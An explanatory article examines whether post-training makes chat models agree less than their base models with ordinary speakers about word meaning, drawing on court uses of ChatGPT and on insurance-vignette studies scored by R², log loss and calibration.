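# Does post-training make chat models agree less with people about the ordinary meaning of words?

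## What are base models, post-training and ordinary meaning, and how is agreement with people measured?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Post-training is all the training that comes after. It turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers who have compared models before and after post-training have found conflicting results on whether it also moves a model's judgments about everyday words away from those of ordinary speakers.

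People already ask chat models what words mean, sometimes when the stakes are high. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on a US federal court of appeals, had to consider whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT, and the reply was yes. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* and advise judges against asking such direct questions, partly because of the data that developers use in post-training.

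### From base model to chat model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from Waldon and colleagues, the text so far is "For a long time I went to bed", and a decent model gives "early" and "late" high probabilities and "crackers" a low one. Training starts with random weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, and gradually changes them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a document. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models, says in the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

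A base model works like autocomplete. Lambert gives one the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida that year and a senator from Arizona. Given the same words, a post-trained model writes a complete sentence about Bush and adds the dates of his two terms.

The classic description of post-training is OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models, in three stages.

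In the first step, instruction tuning, the contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those replies. The training objective in this step is still next-token prediction, and only the text changes, from web pages to pairs of requests and replies.

The researchers then needed a way to score replies that nobody had written in advance. For about 33,000 prompts, they asked the contractors to rank between four and nine of their models' replies, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise choices per prompt. They fitted a reward model to these choices. This is a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. They treated the gap between two replies' scores as the log odds that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. The contractors agreed with one another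 on only 72.6% of comparisons, so the network had no single "human preference" to learn. In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model generated replies to prompts from a pool of 31,000, and the reward model scored them. The PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) then adjusted the language model's weights to increase the score minus a penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned version. Fitting a reward model and then using its scores for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

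The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But they were comparing replies to the sort of request that OpenAI's customers send. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 45.6% were open-ended writing and 3.5% were classification, so questions like "is this thing a vehicle?" were only a small part of what the training rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation, an early sign that optimising for preferred replies can make a model worse at other tasks. They greatly reduced that loss by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

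Developers have since changed most parts of this recipe. One popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to a frozen copy of the model. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of preference training, and much of the feedback they use now comes from other AI models rather than people.

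A newer stage of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not use preferences. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code, and the result determines the reward. Lambert traces the name to the open model Tülu 3 in 2024 and its popularity to DeepSeek R1 in 2025. These tasks give the model no information about what ordinary people mean by a word, so any effect on its judgments of meaning would be a side effect.

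Post-training has also grown in scale. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference examples. In Lambert's rough chronology, DPO dominated open models in 2024, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and more complicated recipes followed in 2025, and training on long tasks with tools came in 2026. He says preference training continues but evolves more slowly and is no longer the industry's main focus. So a finding about InstructGPT-style RLHF may not hold for a 2026 model, and "post-training" may refer to quite different methods in different papers. Many papers also call the resulting chat models "instruct models".

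According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and post-training draws out the useful part. If he is right, a model's knowledge of how people use "vehicle" should survive post-training. Its answers about the word could still change, because drawing out a single helpful reply is different from reporting how opinion divides. Lambert leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning only elicits abilities or teaches new ones.

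### Ordinary meaning as a fact about speakers

The ordinary meaning of a word or phrase is what it conveys to ordinary speakers of the language in a given context. On this definition, it is a fact about a population, like the average height of a country's adults, so no single speaker can settle it by introspection. Courts use ordinary meaning to interpret statutes and contracts. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) observes that jurists usually treat it as an empirical question about how people do understand a text, not how an ideal reader should. In a US Supreme Court oral argument quoted by Waldon and colleagues, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the most useful method might be "a poll of 100" ordinary speakers of English.

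A poll gives an estimate with some error. If 70 of Roberts's 100 people say yes, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. With a thousand people, the interval would shrink to about three points either way.

Tobia ran polls of this kind. In his simplest condition, people answered a series of yes-or-no questions about the noun "vehicle", such as "Is a car a vehicle?" One experiment used 25 such questions with 201 people from an online work platform, 232 law students and 96 US judges. A random share of each group answered the plain questions, and the rest worked from dictionary or corpus data. Laypeople, students and judges all split about 50–50 on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so legal training does not resolve the question. If about a third of the 201 laypeople got the plain question, the margin of error on an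 even split is about 12 points either way, so we can't tell from these data which side most laypeople are on.

Careless answers are another source of error. About 5% of each group denied that cars, buses or even vehicles were vehicles, and Tobia thinks these replies were probably mistakes. If a researcher scores a model against the survey, and the model gives 99.9% to "a car is a vehicle" where the survey share is 95%, the gap may reflect only inattentive respondents.

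A researcher has to choose a cutoff to turn the share of people who answer yes into a statement such as "the ordinary meaning of 'vehicle' includes golf carts". Tobia does not settle on one, and reports his results with cutoffs of 50%, 75% and 90%. Comparisons with language models often do not need a cutoff, because the share of people who answer yes can be compared directly with the probability a model puts on "yes".

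In Martínez (2026), *Traditional and Computational Canons*, 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers interpreted the words at issue in 180 legal disputes where two rules of interpretation supported opposite readings. Around three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading. Disputes that reach a court are harder than everyday cases, but these results suggest that contested wording usually produces a clear majority and a sizeable minority. Evenly divided cases, like the canoe, are at one end of the range.

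Lee and Mouritsen, who advocate searching large collections of text for patterns of use, question whether surveys measure ordinary meaning. They argue that surveys give no privileged access to people's linguistic competence and that Tobia's data leave out syntactic and pragmatic context. The objection about context is reasonable. Tobia himself notes that a ban on "any and all vehicles" in a park plausibly covers bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" may not. A survey that asks about words without context therefore supports conclusions only about questions of that kind, and models should be tested with the same wording that people saw.

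The rival method has its own weakness, which matters for base models. Tobia notes that in some modern text collections nobody calls an airplane a vehicle, yet most of his respondents, including judges, said an airplane is one. People write about what is typical and leave much of what they know unsaid. A base model learns from written text, so its probabilities may not match what people say when asked, even before post-training. Later sections therefore compare two imperfect estimates of human judgment.

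### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers who report that a model "agrees with people" may mean any of three things. Majority agreement requires only that the model's most likely answer be the one most people give. Distributional match is how close the model's distribution of answers is to people's, including the answers only a minority give. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

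Suppose that 70% of people in a survey say an object is a vehicle, a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, and the chat model made from it gives 0.98. Both models favor the majority's answer, so a test of majority agreement shows no difference between them on this item. Over a set of items, a model's score is the fraction on which it favors the majority's answer.

For distributional match the most common measure is negative log-likelihood, or log loss. Draw a respondent at random, look up the probability that the model gave to that person's answer, and take minus its logarithm. If p is the share of people who say yes and q the model's probability of yes, the expected value is

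log loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

Loss is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The base model's loss is about 0.62 and the chat model's is about 1.19. The lowest possible loss on this item is 0.61, which a model gets by giving exactly 0.70. This minimum is above zero because people disagree with one another. The base model's loss is therefore almost as low as possible. A model that gave 0.5 to every question would have a loss of 0.69, so the chat model does worse than that model even though it favors the majority answer. Nearly all of the chat model's loss comes from the 30% of people who said no, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.02.

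The ranking of these two models would reverse on a less contested item. If their probabilities stayed at 0.62 and 0.98, their losses would be equal when about 87% of people said yes, and above that share the chat model would have the lower loss. Sharpening, the concentration of probability on answers that were already likely, raises the loss where people disagree and lowers it where they nearly agree. A chat model can therefore score better than its base model on a test made up of cars and buses, but worse on one made up of canoes.

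Log loss has no upper limit, and a single near-zero probability on an answer that some people gave can dominate an average. Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this. Write P for the people's distribution, Q for the model's, and M for the halfway mixture of the two. Then

distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], where KL(P‖M) = Σ P × log(P/M), summed over the possible answers.

With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, the result is 0.07 between the base model and the survey, and 0.35 between the chat model and the survey.

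Other papers work across items instead of within them. They line up the human share p for each item with the model's q and compute a correlation,

r = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²],

where the bar marks an average over items. Correlation shows whether the two rise and fall together and ignores whether they are on the same scale. R² in its strict form does not ignore scale:

R² = 1 − Σ(p − q)² / Σ(p − p̄)².

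Strict R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a model that does only as well as predicting the average share every time, and negative for a model that does worse. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people say yes on four invented items, and a sharpened model gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98. The model matches the majority on every item and its correlation with people is 0.89, but its strict R² is −0.77. Many authors also use the name R² for the square of the correlation, which here would be 0.80, so an R² in a results table is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

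Calibration has its own standard measure, expected calibration error. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers in it that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |fraction right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

Unlike in arithmetic, a "right" answer about ordinary meaning can be defined in more than one way, and the definition can reverse which model's confidence looks more accurate. Suppose there were a hundred items exactly like the one above, each with 70% of people saying yes. If "right" means agreeing with the majority, both models are right every time, so the chat model's confidence of 0.98 is only 0.02 too low, while the base model's 0.62 is 0.38 too low. If "right" means agreeing with a respondent drawn at random,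 both models are right 70% of the time, so the chat model's confidence is 0.28 too high, while the base model's is only 0.08 too low.

| Invented item: 70% of people say yes | Base model (0.62) | Chat model (0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | yes | yes |
| Expected log loss, in nats (floor 0.61) | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Calibration gap, "right" = majority answer | 0.38 | 0.02 |
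| Calibration gap, "right" = a random person's answer | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Even when calibration is measured against a random respondent, a well-calibrated model can match people poorly. Suppose 90% of people say yes to half the items and 50% say yes to the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every item is right about a random respondent 70% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but it misses the share of people who say yes by 20 points on every item.

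Survey error affects all of these figures. If the 70% came from 100 people, its 95% confidence interval is 61% to 79%. That range includes the base model's 0.62, so the survey can't show whether that model differs from a perfect one. The chat model's 0.98 is far outside the range. Small surveys are therefore enough to detect heavy sharpening, but they can't reliably rank two models that are both roughly right.

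### Why compare a model with its own base

To show what post-training does, Waldon and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for a haiku about a university football team. GPT-4o, a chat model, wrote one. The older base model davinci-002 produced a line about a competition prize, as if the request had come from a contest announcement. The example illustrates how chat and base models differ, but it can't isolate the effect of post-training. Waldon and colleagues attribute the difference to training data only "in part", because the two models come from different generations. If the models also differed in how often they agreed with people about the ordinary meaning of words, nobody could tell whether the cause was post-training, a larger network or newer text.

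A paired comparison rules out those rival explanations. The researcher tests a base model and the post-trained model made from it on the same items and against the same survey. Both models have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a gap between their scores. Quirks in the items or the sample of respondents also affect both scores, though not always equally, as the 87% crossover shows. The remaining explanations are post-training itself and the way the researcher puts the question to each model and reads off the answer, which needs separate treatment.

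Comparing a model before and after post-training requires access to both versions. Waldon and colleagues point out that the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closed, so outsiders have to run such tests on open models or rely on what a company reports about its own. This comparison also measures only the combined effect of post-training. To attribute a change to preference training rather than instruction tuning, a researcher needs access to the intermediate versions and has to test the model after each stage.

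Base models are also a less clean baseline than they were in 2022. Lambert notes that they are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and "midtraining", an extra phase between pretraining and post-training, and Waldon and colleagues add that the outputs of older language models end up in the training data of newer ones. A recent base model may have absorbed a good deal of chatbot prose before post-training. If so, a paired comparison would show a small gap even if chatbot-style text had shifted the model's sense of words considerably, because some of that shift would already be present in the base model.

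## Do chat models agree less than base models with lay readers of legal texts?

The question is a practical one because a judge has consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, where one issue was whether installing a trampoline counted as landscaping, Judge Newsom tried dictionaries first. According to *Beyond Words* (Scher 2025), one dictionary limited landscaping to natural features, which would exclude walkways and accent lights, and another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. Newsom thought all of these were landscaping, and he preferred ChatGPT's definition, which covered changes to an outdoor space for "aesthetic or practical purposes". The court decided the case on another ground. The landscaper's insurance application, which is part of the contract under Alabama law, said that his work did not include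 recreational or playground equipment.

*United States v. Deleon*, later the same year, concerned a robber who had pointed a gun at a shop cashier. He faced a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" the cashier, a phrase that the federal Sentencing Guidelines illustrate with victims who are tied, bound or locked up. The court held that he had restrained the cashier, because the threat left the cashier no practical choice but to stay put. Newsom agreed, and he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording varied, but Scher reports that the definitions consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or a physical device.

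The variation troubled Newsom at first, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, but he then decided that it resembled the variation among ordinary speakers, so repeated queries might substitute for a broad survey. The post's author objects that each chatbot is one model with one set of training data. That objection is incomplete, because a single model can assign a probability of 0.7 to an answer that 70% of people give. But the replies don't look much like a survey of a divided public. If 70% of people thought restraint requires tangible force, the chance that ten random people would all think so is only about 3%. Either the public is close to unanimous about the phrase, or the chatbots' answers are more concentrated than the public's.

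Newsom trusted the models because of the breadth of their training data, which he thought ranged from Hemingway novels to gossip magazines and comment threads. He argued that a model trained on so much ordinary writing can predict how ordinary people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, call this the "omniscience" argument. Supporters also hope that using models will make judging more objective. Pruss and Allen reply that judges must still use discretion to get from a model's output to an ordinary meaning.

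The omniscience argument is about pretraining, but Newsom questioned chat models. If post-training changes a model's judgments about words, evidence about the pretraining data does not show that the chat model's answers are sound.

### Reasons to expect a gap

Waldon and colleagues call it a "myth" that developers optimise chatbots to produce correct statements about ordinary language, one of four myths that they think mislead lawyers. RLHF rewards replies that people seem likely to prefer, so a confident, well-organised definition can earn a high score even if most speakers would use the word more broadly or narrowly. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) also worry that private interests shape the models, which makes them unreliable for settling questions about language.

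These arguments show that chat models aren't guaranteed to agree with ordinary speakers, but not that base models agree more. Pretraining doesn't reward true statements about usage either, since it only rewards predicting the next token. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked about the meaning of a word draws mostly on what people have written about language, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, and less on how people use the word. If they are right, base and chat models share this weakness. The practice chat models get at answering questions might even help them apply what they have absorbed to new cases, so whether post-training raises or lowers agreement has to be measured.

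### Choi's five contract disputes

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (titled *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* in an August 2025 version), Choi (2025) asks whether models can serve as "AI judges" that answer legal questions. Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, calls the study the go-to rebuttal to predictions that AI will replace judges.

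Hoffman and Arbel had used five contract disputes to argue that models can help courts interpret contracts, and had tried 20 machine-written rewordings. Choi took the same disputes and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each, varying the facts, the question and the disputed term, then measured the relative probability of the two possible answers. Kieffaber reports that the answers changed with the wording, as do Purushothama and colleagues. Kieffaber has an interest in the result, because his paper promotes a competing system. But Purushothama and colleagues, who have no such product, call the instability considerable and say it appeared across models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

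Choi is also understood to blame post-training, in part, for poor agreement between models and a survey of lay people. These second-hand accounts do not support that claim, because neither gives the survey's questions, its sample, or a score for any base model alongside the chat model made from it. They show only that the answers are unstable, and a chat model can be unstable without being further from people on average than its base model.

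Five disputes would also be too few to rank models reliably by their agreement with people. The 2,000 rewordings show precisely how much a model's answer to one dispute can vary, but they don't add any disputes. If a model's answers to the five had a correlation of 0.8 with the survey, the 95% interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99 by the usual approximation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost perfect.

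### The insurance vignettes

Purushothama and colleagues used far more items and several base models paired with chat versions. They took 138 insurance disputes, based on 46 real-world policy scenarios, from a 2023 study led by Waldon, who is also one of their co-authors. Each dispute describes a type of cover, its definition in the policy and a loss that may or may not be covered. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident breaks the GPS device in his car. For the 2023 study, about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States judged whether such claims were covered, answering yes, no or can't decide. Each dispute received about 30 answers.

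With 30 answers to a vignette, an even split has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. That is wide for any one vignette but matters less across 138 of them. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that predicted them perfectly would still have an R² of only about 0.94 because of sampling error, so sampling error alone can't explain scores far below that.

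The researchers tested 15 models. Twelve of them form six pairs, each with a base model and its post-trained version. The pairs cover four sizes of Meta's Llama 3, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 7B. The other three models are GPT-2, GPT-4 and Ministral 8B, a post-trained model from Mistral. Each prompt gave the policy and the loss, told the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand a key term, and asked whether the person was covered. The researchers inferred the model's judgment from the probabilities of the first token of its answer, a method with general problems discussed later.

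They worded the question in nine ways without changing its content. In the plainest version, they asked whether John is covered, "yes or no", and in another they reversed the order to "no or yes". In others, they asked whether he is *not* covered, or whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement that he is or is not covered. The last two versions have lettered options, one in each order. For the versions with negation, they converted the answers so that "yes, he is not covered" counts as a judgment of "not covered".

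To compare a model with people, they took the difference

Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered),

which runs from −1 to 1, and fitted a straight line from Δ to the share of people who said the claim was covered. Their R² describes the fit of that line, so it is the square of the correlation and not the strict version.

For each model, the paper's main comparison uses whichever of the nine forms gave the highest R². The accuracy column below shows the share of vignettes for which the fitted line predicted the human majority's answer. Always answering "covered" would score 61%.

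| Model | Base: best form, R² | Post-trained: best form, R² | Accuracy, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | options reversed, 0.25 | yes/no, 0.52 | 69% → 79% |
| Llama 8B | agreement, 0.04 | options, 0.20 | 58% → 67% |
| Llama 3B | disagreement, 0.03 | yes/no, 0.06 | 42% → 59% |
| Llama 1B | no/yes, 0.01 | negation, 0.01 | 38% → 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | no/yes, 0.07 | yes/no, 0.18 | 64% → 64% |
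| Gemma 7B | yes/no, 0.10 | negation, 0.06 | 59% → 60% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | yes/no, 0.60 | 83% |

This table gives no evidence that post-training generally makes models agree less with lay readers. The post-trained model agrees with them more than its base model does in four of the six pairs, equally in one, and slightly less in the Gemma pair. The largest model gains the most.

The gain for Llama 70B is probably real, since the rough 95% intervals are 0.13 to 0.38 for the base model and 0.40 to 0.63 for the post-trained one. The gain for Llama 8B is also larger than chance would usually produce. The rise in OLMo and the fall in Gemma could both be noise. These intervals are a little too narrow, because each policy scenario has about three vignettes, which are not fully independent.

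Choosing the best of nine forms inflates every score, and the inflation matters most for scores near zero. If the nine forms were independent tries, a model whose answers were unrelated to people's would still reach an R² of about 0.05 on its best form one time in twenty. The 3B and 1B pairs and the base Llama 8B are therefore hard to tell apart from such a model. For the base Llama 3B and both Llama 1B models, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, meaning that fewer people tended to favor "covered" when the model favored it more strongly.

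Although each model's score comes from its best form, the direction of the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 70B, OLMo, Llama 8B and Gemma holds on at least one shared form. The base Llama 70B reached 0.25 on its best form, so it scored at most 0.25 on the plain yes/no form, where the post-trained model reached 0.52. The same reasoning gives a gain of at least 0.11 for OLMo on the yes/no form and at least 0.16 for Llama 8B on the options form. Gemma got worse on the yes/no form, where the base model reached 0.10 and the post-trained model scored at most 0.06. These directions might not hold on all nine forms, and a judge who asks a question in another way doesn't benefit from a researcher's choice of the best form.

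### One-sided answers and the form of the question

Several models gave the same answer to almost every vignette, a problem that R² doesn't show. On the plain yes/no form, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 vignettes, including three that gave the same answer to all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. The six are evenly split between base and post-trained models.

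The next table shows how post-training changed these habits. The human majority favored "covered" on 84 vignettes. The last two columns count the vignettes on which the model gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine question forms.

| Model | "Covered" on yes/no form: base | "Covered" on yes/no form: post-trained | Seven or more forms agree: base | Seven or more forms agree: post-trained |
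|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 | 37 | 80 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 | 46 | 93 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 | 3 | 15 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 | 69 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 | 36 | 98 |

Post-training moved Llama 8B from a near-human total of 80 to zero, and Gemma from too few "covered" answers to far too many. Llama 3B moved in the opposite direction from Gemma. Post-training didn't push the models consistently towards yes or no, so a general habit of agreeing with the user, which some researchers have found in chat models, would not explain these results.

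The totals can also mislead. The base Llama 8B comes within four of the human total, but its best R² is 0.04, so it answered "covered" about as often as people did but on the wrong vignettes. Its post-trained version never answered "covered" on this form. On the options form, its probabilities carried more information about people's views, but a lawyer who read only the answers would not see it.

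The chat model was more consistent across forms than the base model in five of the six pairs, and much more consistent in three of them. The exception was Llama 1B, whose chat model split five forms to four on 129 of the 138 vignettes. A model that always answered "yes" and always picked the same letter would also split five to four, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes/no questions and "not covered" in the other three, while the same letter means "covered" in one of the two options questions and "not covered" in the other.

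Even the better models' judgments varied considerably with the wording of the question. Across all 15 models, the nine forms of the question produced a unanimous judgment in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and vignette, and five of those nine were GPT-4's. Asking whether the model *disagrees* that the person is covered caused the most trouble. In 1,256 combinations, this form produced the opposite of the judgment that most forms gave for that model and vignette, compared with 188 for the plain yes/no form. Some of this difficulty is to be expected, since people also struggle with stacked negatives, as the researchers acknowledge for their most convoluted form. People did not answer all nine forms, so there is no human rate for comparison.

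Post-training did not remove this sensitivity to wording in Llama 70B. Switching from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" changed the rate of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the post-trained one. Wording also affected how well the post-trained model matched people's judgments. Its R² halved from 0.52 on the yes/no form to 0.26 on the "is not covered" question, where nearly all its answers were "not covered". On another form, its judgments correlated negatively with people's.

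### Better tracking, but not always closer shares

The slopes that Purushothama and colleagues report show whether a model's probabilities are also on the same scale as the human shares. A model that matched people exactly would have a slope of 0.5, because Δ covers a range of 2 and the human share covers a range of 1. A steeper slope means the model's probabilities vary too little between vignettes, and a flatter one means they vary too much for the signal they carry.

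The base models vary too little. Llama 70B's slope is 2.0 before post-training and 0.65 after, which is close to ideal. OLMo's slope falls from 1.3 to 0.21 and Gemma's from 1.4 to 0.21, from above the ideal to below it. GPT-4's is 0.26. The ranges of the probabilities on the yes/no form show the same pattern. The base Llama 70B gave the two judgments probabilities between 0.21 and 0.48, while GPT-4's ranged from 0 to 1.

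These slopes also give a limit on the strict R². Turn Δ into a predicted share, q = (Δ + 1)/2, and compare it with the human share p. If the fitted line has slope m and the published fit is R², the strict version can be no higher than

R² × (1/m − 1/(4m²)).

At m = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the two measures are equal. Any overall lean towards "covered" or "not covered" lowers the strict score further, so these values are upper limits. They are calculated from the paper's rounded figures, at each model's best form, and the paper does not report them.

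| Model | Published R², base → post-trained | Highest possible strict R², base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.25 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.49 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.03 → 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.04 → −0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.06 → −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

For OLMo, the answer depends on the measure. Post-training made it better at identifying which claims people would accept, but its raw probabilities would then predict the human shares less accurately than the average share would. The contrast is greater for GPT-4, which has the best correlation of all 15 models and matches the majority's answer 83% of the time. But as estimates of how many people would say "covered", its probabilities are hardly better than using the average share for every vignette. For Llama 70B, post-training improves the potential for a close match on both measures.

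Base models are not good estimators here either. Their strict scores are low because they barely distinguish one vignette from another, partly because they gave some of their probability to words other than "yes" and "no". A researcher could rescale the answers of either kind of model with the fitted line and recover the published R², but fitting that line requires human answers, which a judge with a new dispute doesn't have.

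This pattern fits an earlier result on the same vignettes. Purushothama and colleagues report that InstructGPT predicted more consensus than people showed in the 2023 study, and that a few worked examples in the prompt reduced this error. The 2023 study gives no base-model figure for comparison.

### How clean the comparison is

The strongest result is the rise from 0.25 to 0.52 for Llama 70B, but it compares a base model from the 3.1 release with a post-trained model from 3.3. Unless Meta built the 3.3 model on the 3.1 base, newer pretraining could account for some of the rise. The 8B models are both from the 3.1 release, and they show a smaller gain.

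Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test the omniscience argument, which is based on pretraining data and not the later stages, so they chose models that they describe as having only pretraining or minimal post-training, apart from GPT-4. That description may understate the post-training. They do not list each model's training stages in the main text, and in Lambert's chronology DPO already dominated open models in 2024, the year of the Llama 3 and Gemma reports that they cite. Post-trained models from that period may well have been through preference training as well as instruction tuning. The gains therefore can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone, and they don't show that preference training is harmless.

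The people and the models answered slightly different questions. The survey asked whether a claim was covered under the policy as written, while the prompts told the model to consider *just* how ordinary speakers would understand one term. This difference matters in the researchers' own example of a GPT-4 failure. Belinda's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people said she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", with a Δ of 0.85. The prompt had directed GPT-4 to the words "internal source", which plausibly describe a bathtub inside a house. The survey question also let people consider that the policy covers water and the tub held paint.

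If that is what happened, GPT-4 gave a reasonable answer to a narrower question. A model trained to follow instructions may follow the word "just" more strictly than its base model does, so mismatched wording could make post-trained models look further from people than they are. The mismatch could also have increased their agreement with people on other vignettes, by pointing them to the term that people found decisive. Surveying people with the exact wording given to the models would settle this.

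The vignettes have been public since 2023, and the researchers have not ruled out that some models saw them in training. A base model and its post-trained version would share any exposure from pretraining, but one might make better use of it than the other.

### Why the two studies could disagree

If Choi's full results show that base models are closer to lay people than chat models are, the insurance results would not refute him, because the studies differ in several ways that could each change the answer.

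One difference is the choice of items. Scholars picked the five contract disputes to illustrate hard questions of interpretation, so the disputes could easily divide people, and sharpening reduces a model's agreement with people most when people are divided. The 138 insurance vignettes vary more, so a model's answers can correlate highly with people's if it separates claims that nearly everyone would accept from claims that nearly everyone would reject.

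The choice of measure could matter even more. OLMo's post-trained version does better than its base by correlation but worse by strict R². Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model on the same items if one compared its probabilities directly with survey shares and the other fitted a line first. Choi used the relative probability of two answers, while Purushothama and colleagues used the difference between two probabilities and then rescaled it.

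The studies also reword their questions differently. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the rewordings that Claude wrote for Choi sometimes changed the content of a dispute more than the nine fixed forms do. A model that changed its answer might then have been responding correctly to different facts. But averaging over thousands of wordings avoids having to choose the best one. Base and chat models could rank differently on an average form than on their best forms, and the best-form scores don't show whether they do.

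An experiment could separate these explanations by giving Choi's disputes and the insurance vignettes to the same pairs of models, surveying people with the same wording, and reporting both correlation and log loss for every question form. Until then, the insurance study is the better evidence on the narrow question of whether post-training destroys a model's ability to track lay judgments, and it clearly does not in the larger Llama models.

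### Tests of chat models alone

Several other legal studies sometimes cited in this debate measure how well chat models agree with people. They don't include a base model, so they can't show how post-training affected that agreement.

The most favorable result comes from Martínez, whose surveys of lawyers and non-lawyers the first section described. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority in 78% of Martínez's disputes, and in 83% of those with a clear majority. The 83% happens to equal GPT-4's accuracy on the insurance vignettes, though that accuracy depends on a threshold fitted to the human answers. Martínez concludes that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues interpret similar numbers as evidence of a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Both readings are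 fair, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, and judges also make errors about lay understanding.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* reports that models' judgments are closer to those of lay people than to those of lawyers. This is relevant to the worry that chat models have learned to talk like lawyers, but the study tests no base models, so it doesn't show whether their judgments were closer still to those of lay people. Harvard Law School's article *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes work by Chen, who put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader". Okediji, commenting in the same article, said the work shows that models currently do not interpret texts as people do. All three systems are chat models, so this result doesn't show whether post-training caused the difference.

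Scher's own experiment tested whether GPT-4 Turbo would call legal text ambiguous when a federal appeals court had. The two differed in four of eight cases, a sample so small that the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 16% to 84%. The experiment also compared the model with judges rather than lay readers, and a chat model could disagree with a court because it reads the text as the public does.

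Newer models may have solved part of the problem. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen and colleagues collected fresh human answers to materials based on the insurance vignettes and tested GPT-5 with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Purushothama and colleagues, two of whom worked on the follow-up, report that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the question, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. A lawyer who rephrases a question to such a model and gets the same answer each time therefore has little reason to take that consistency as evidence of what ordinary readers think.

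## What do tests of word similarity, association and plausibility show?

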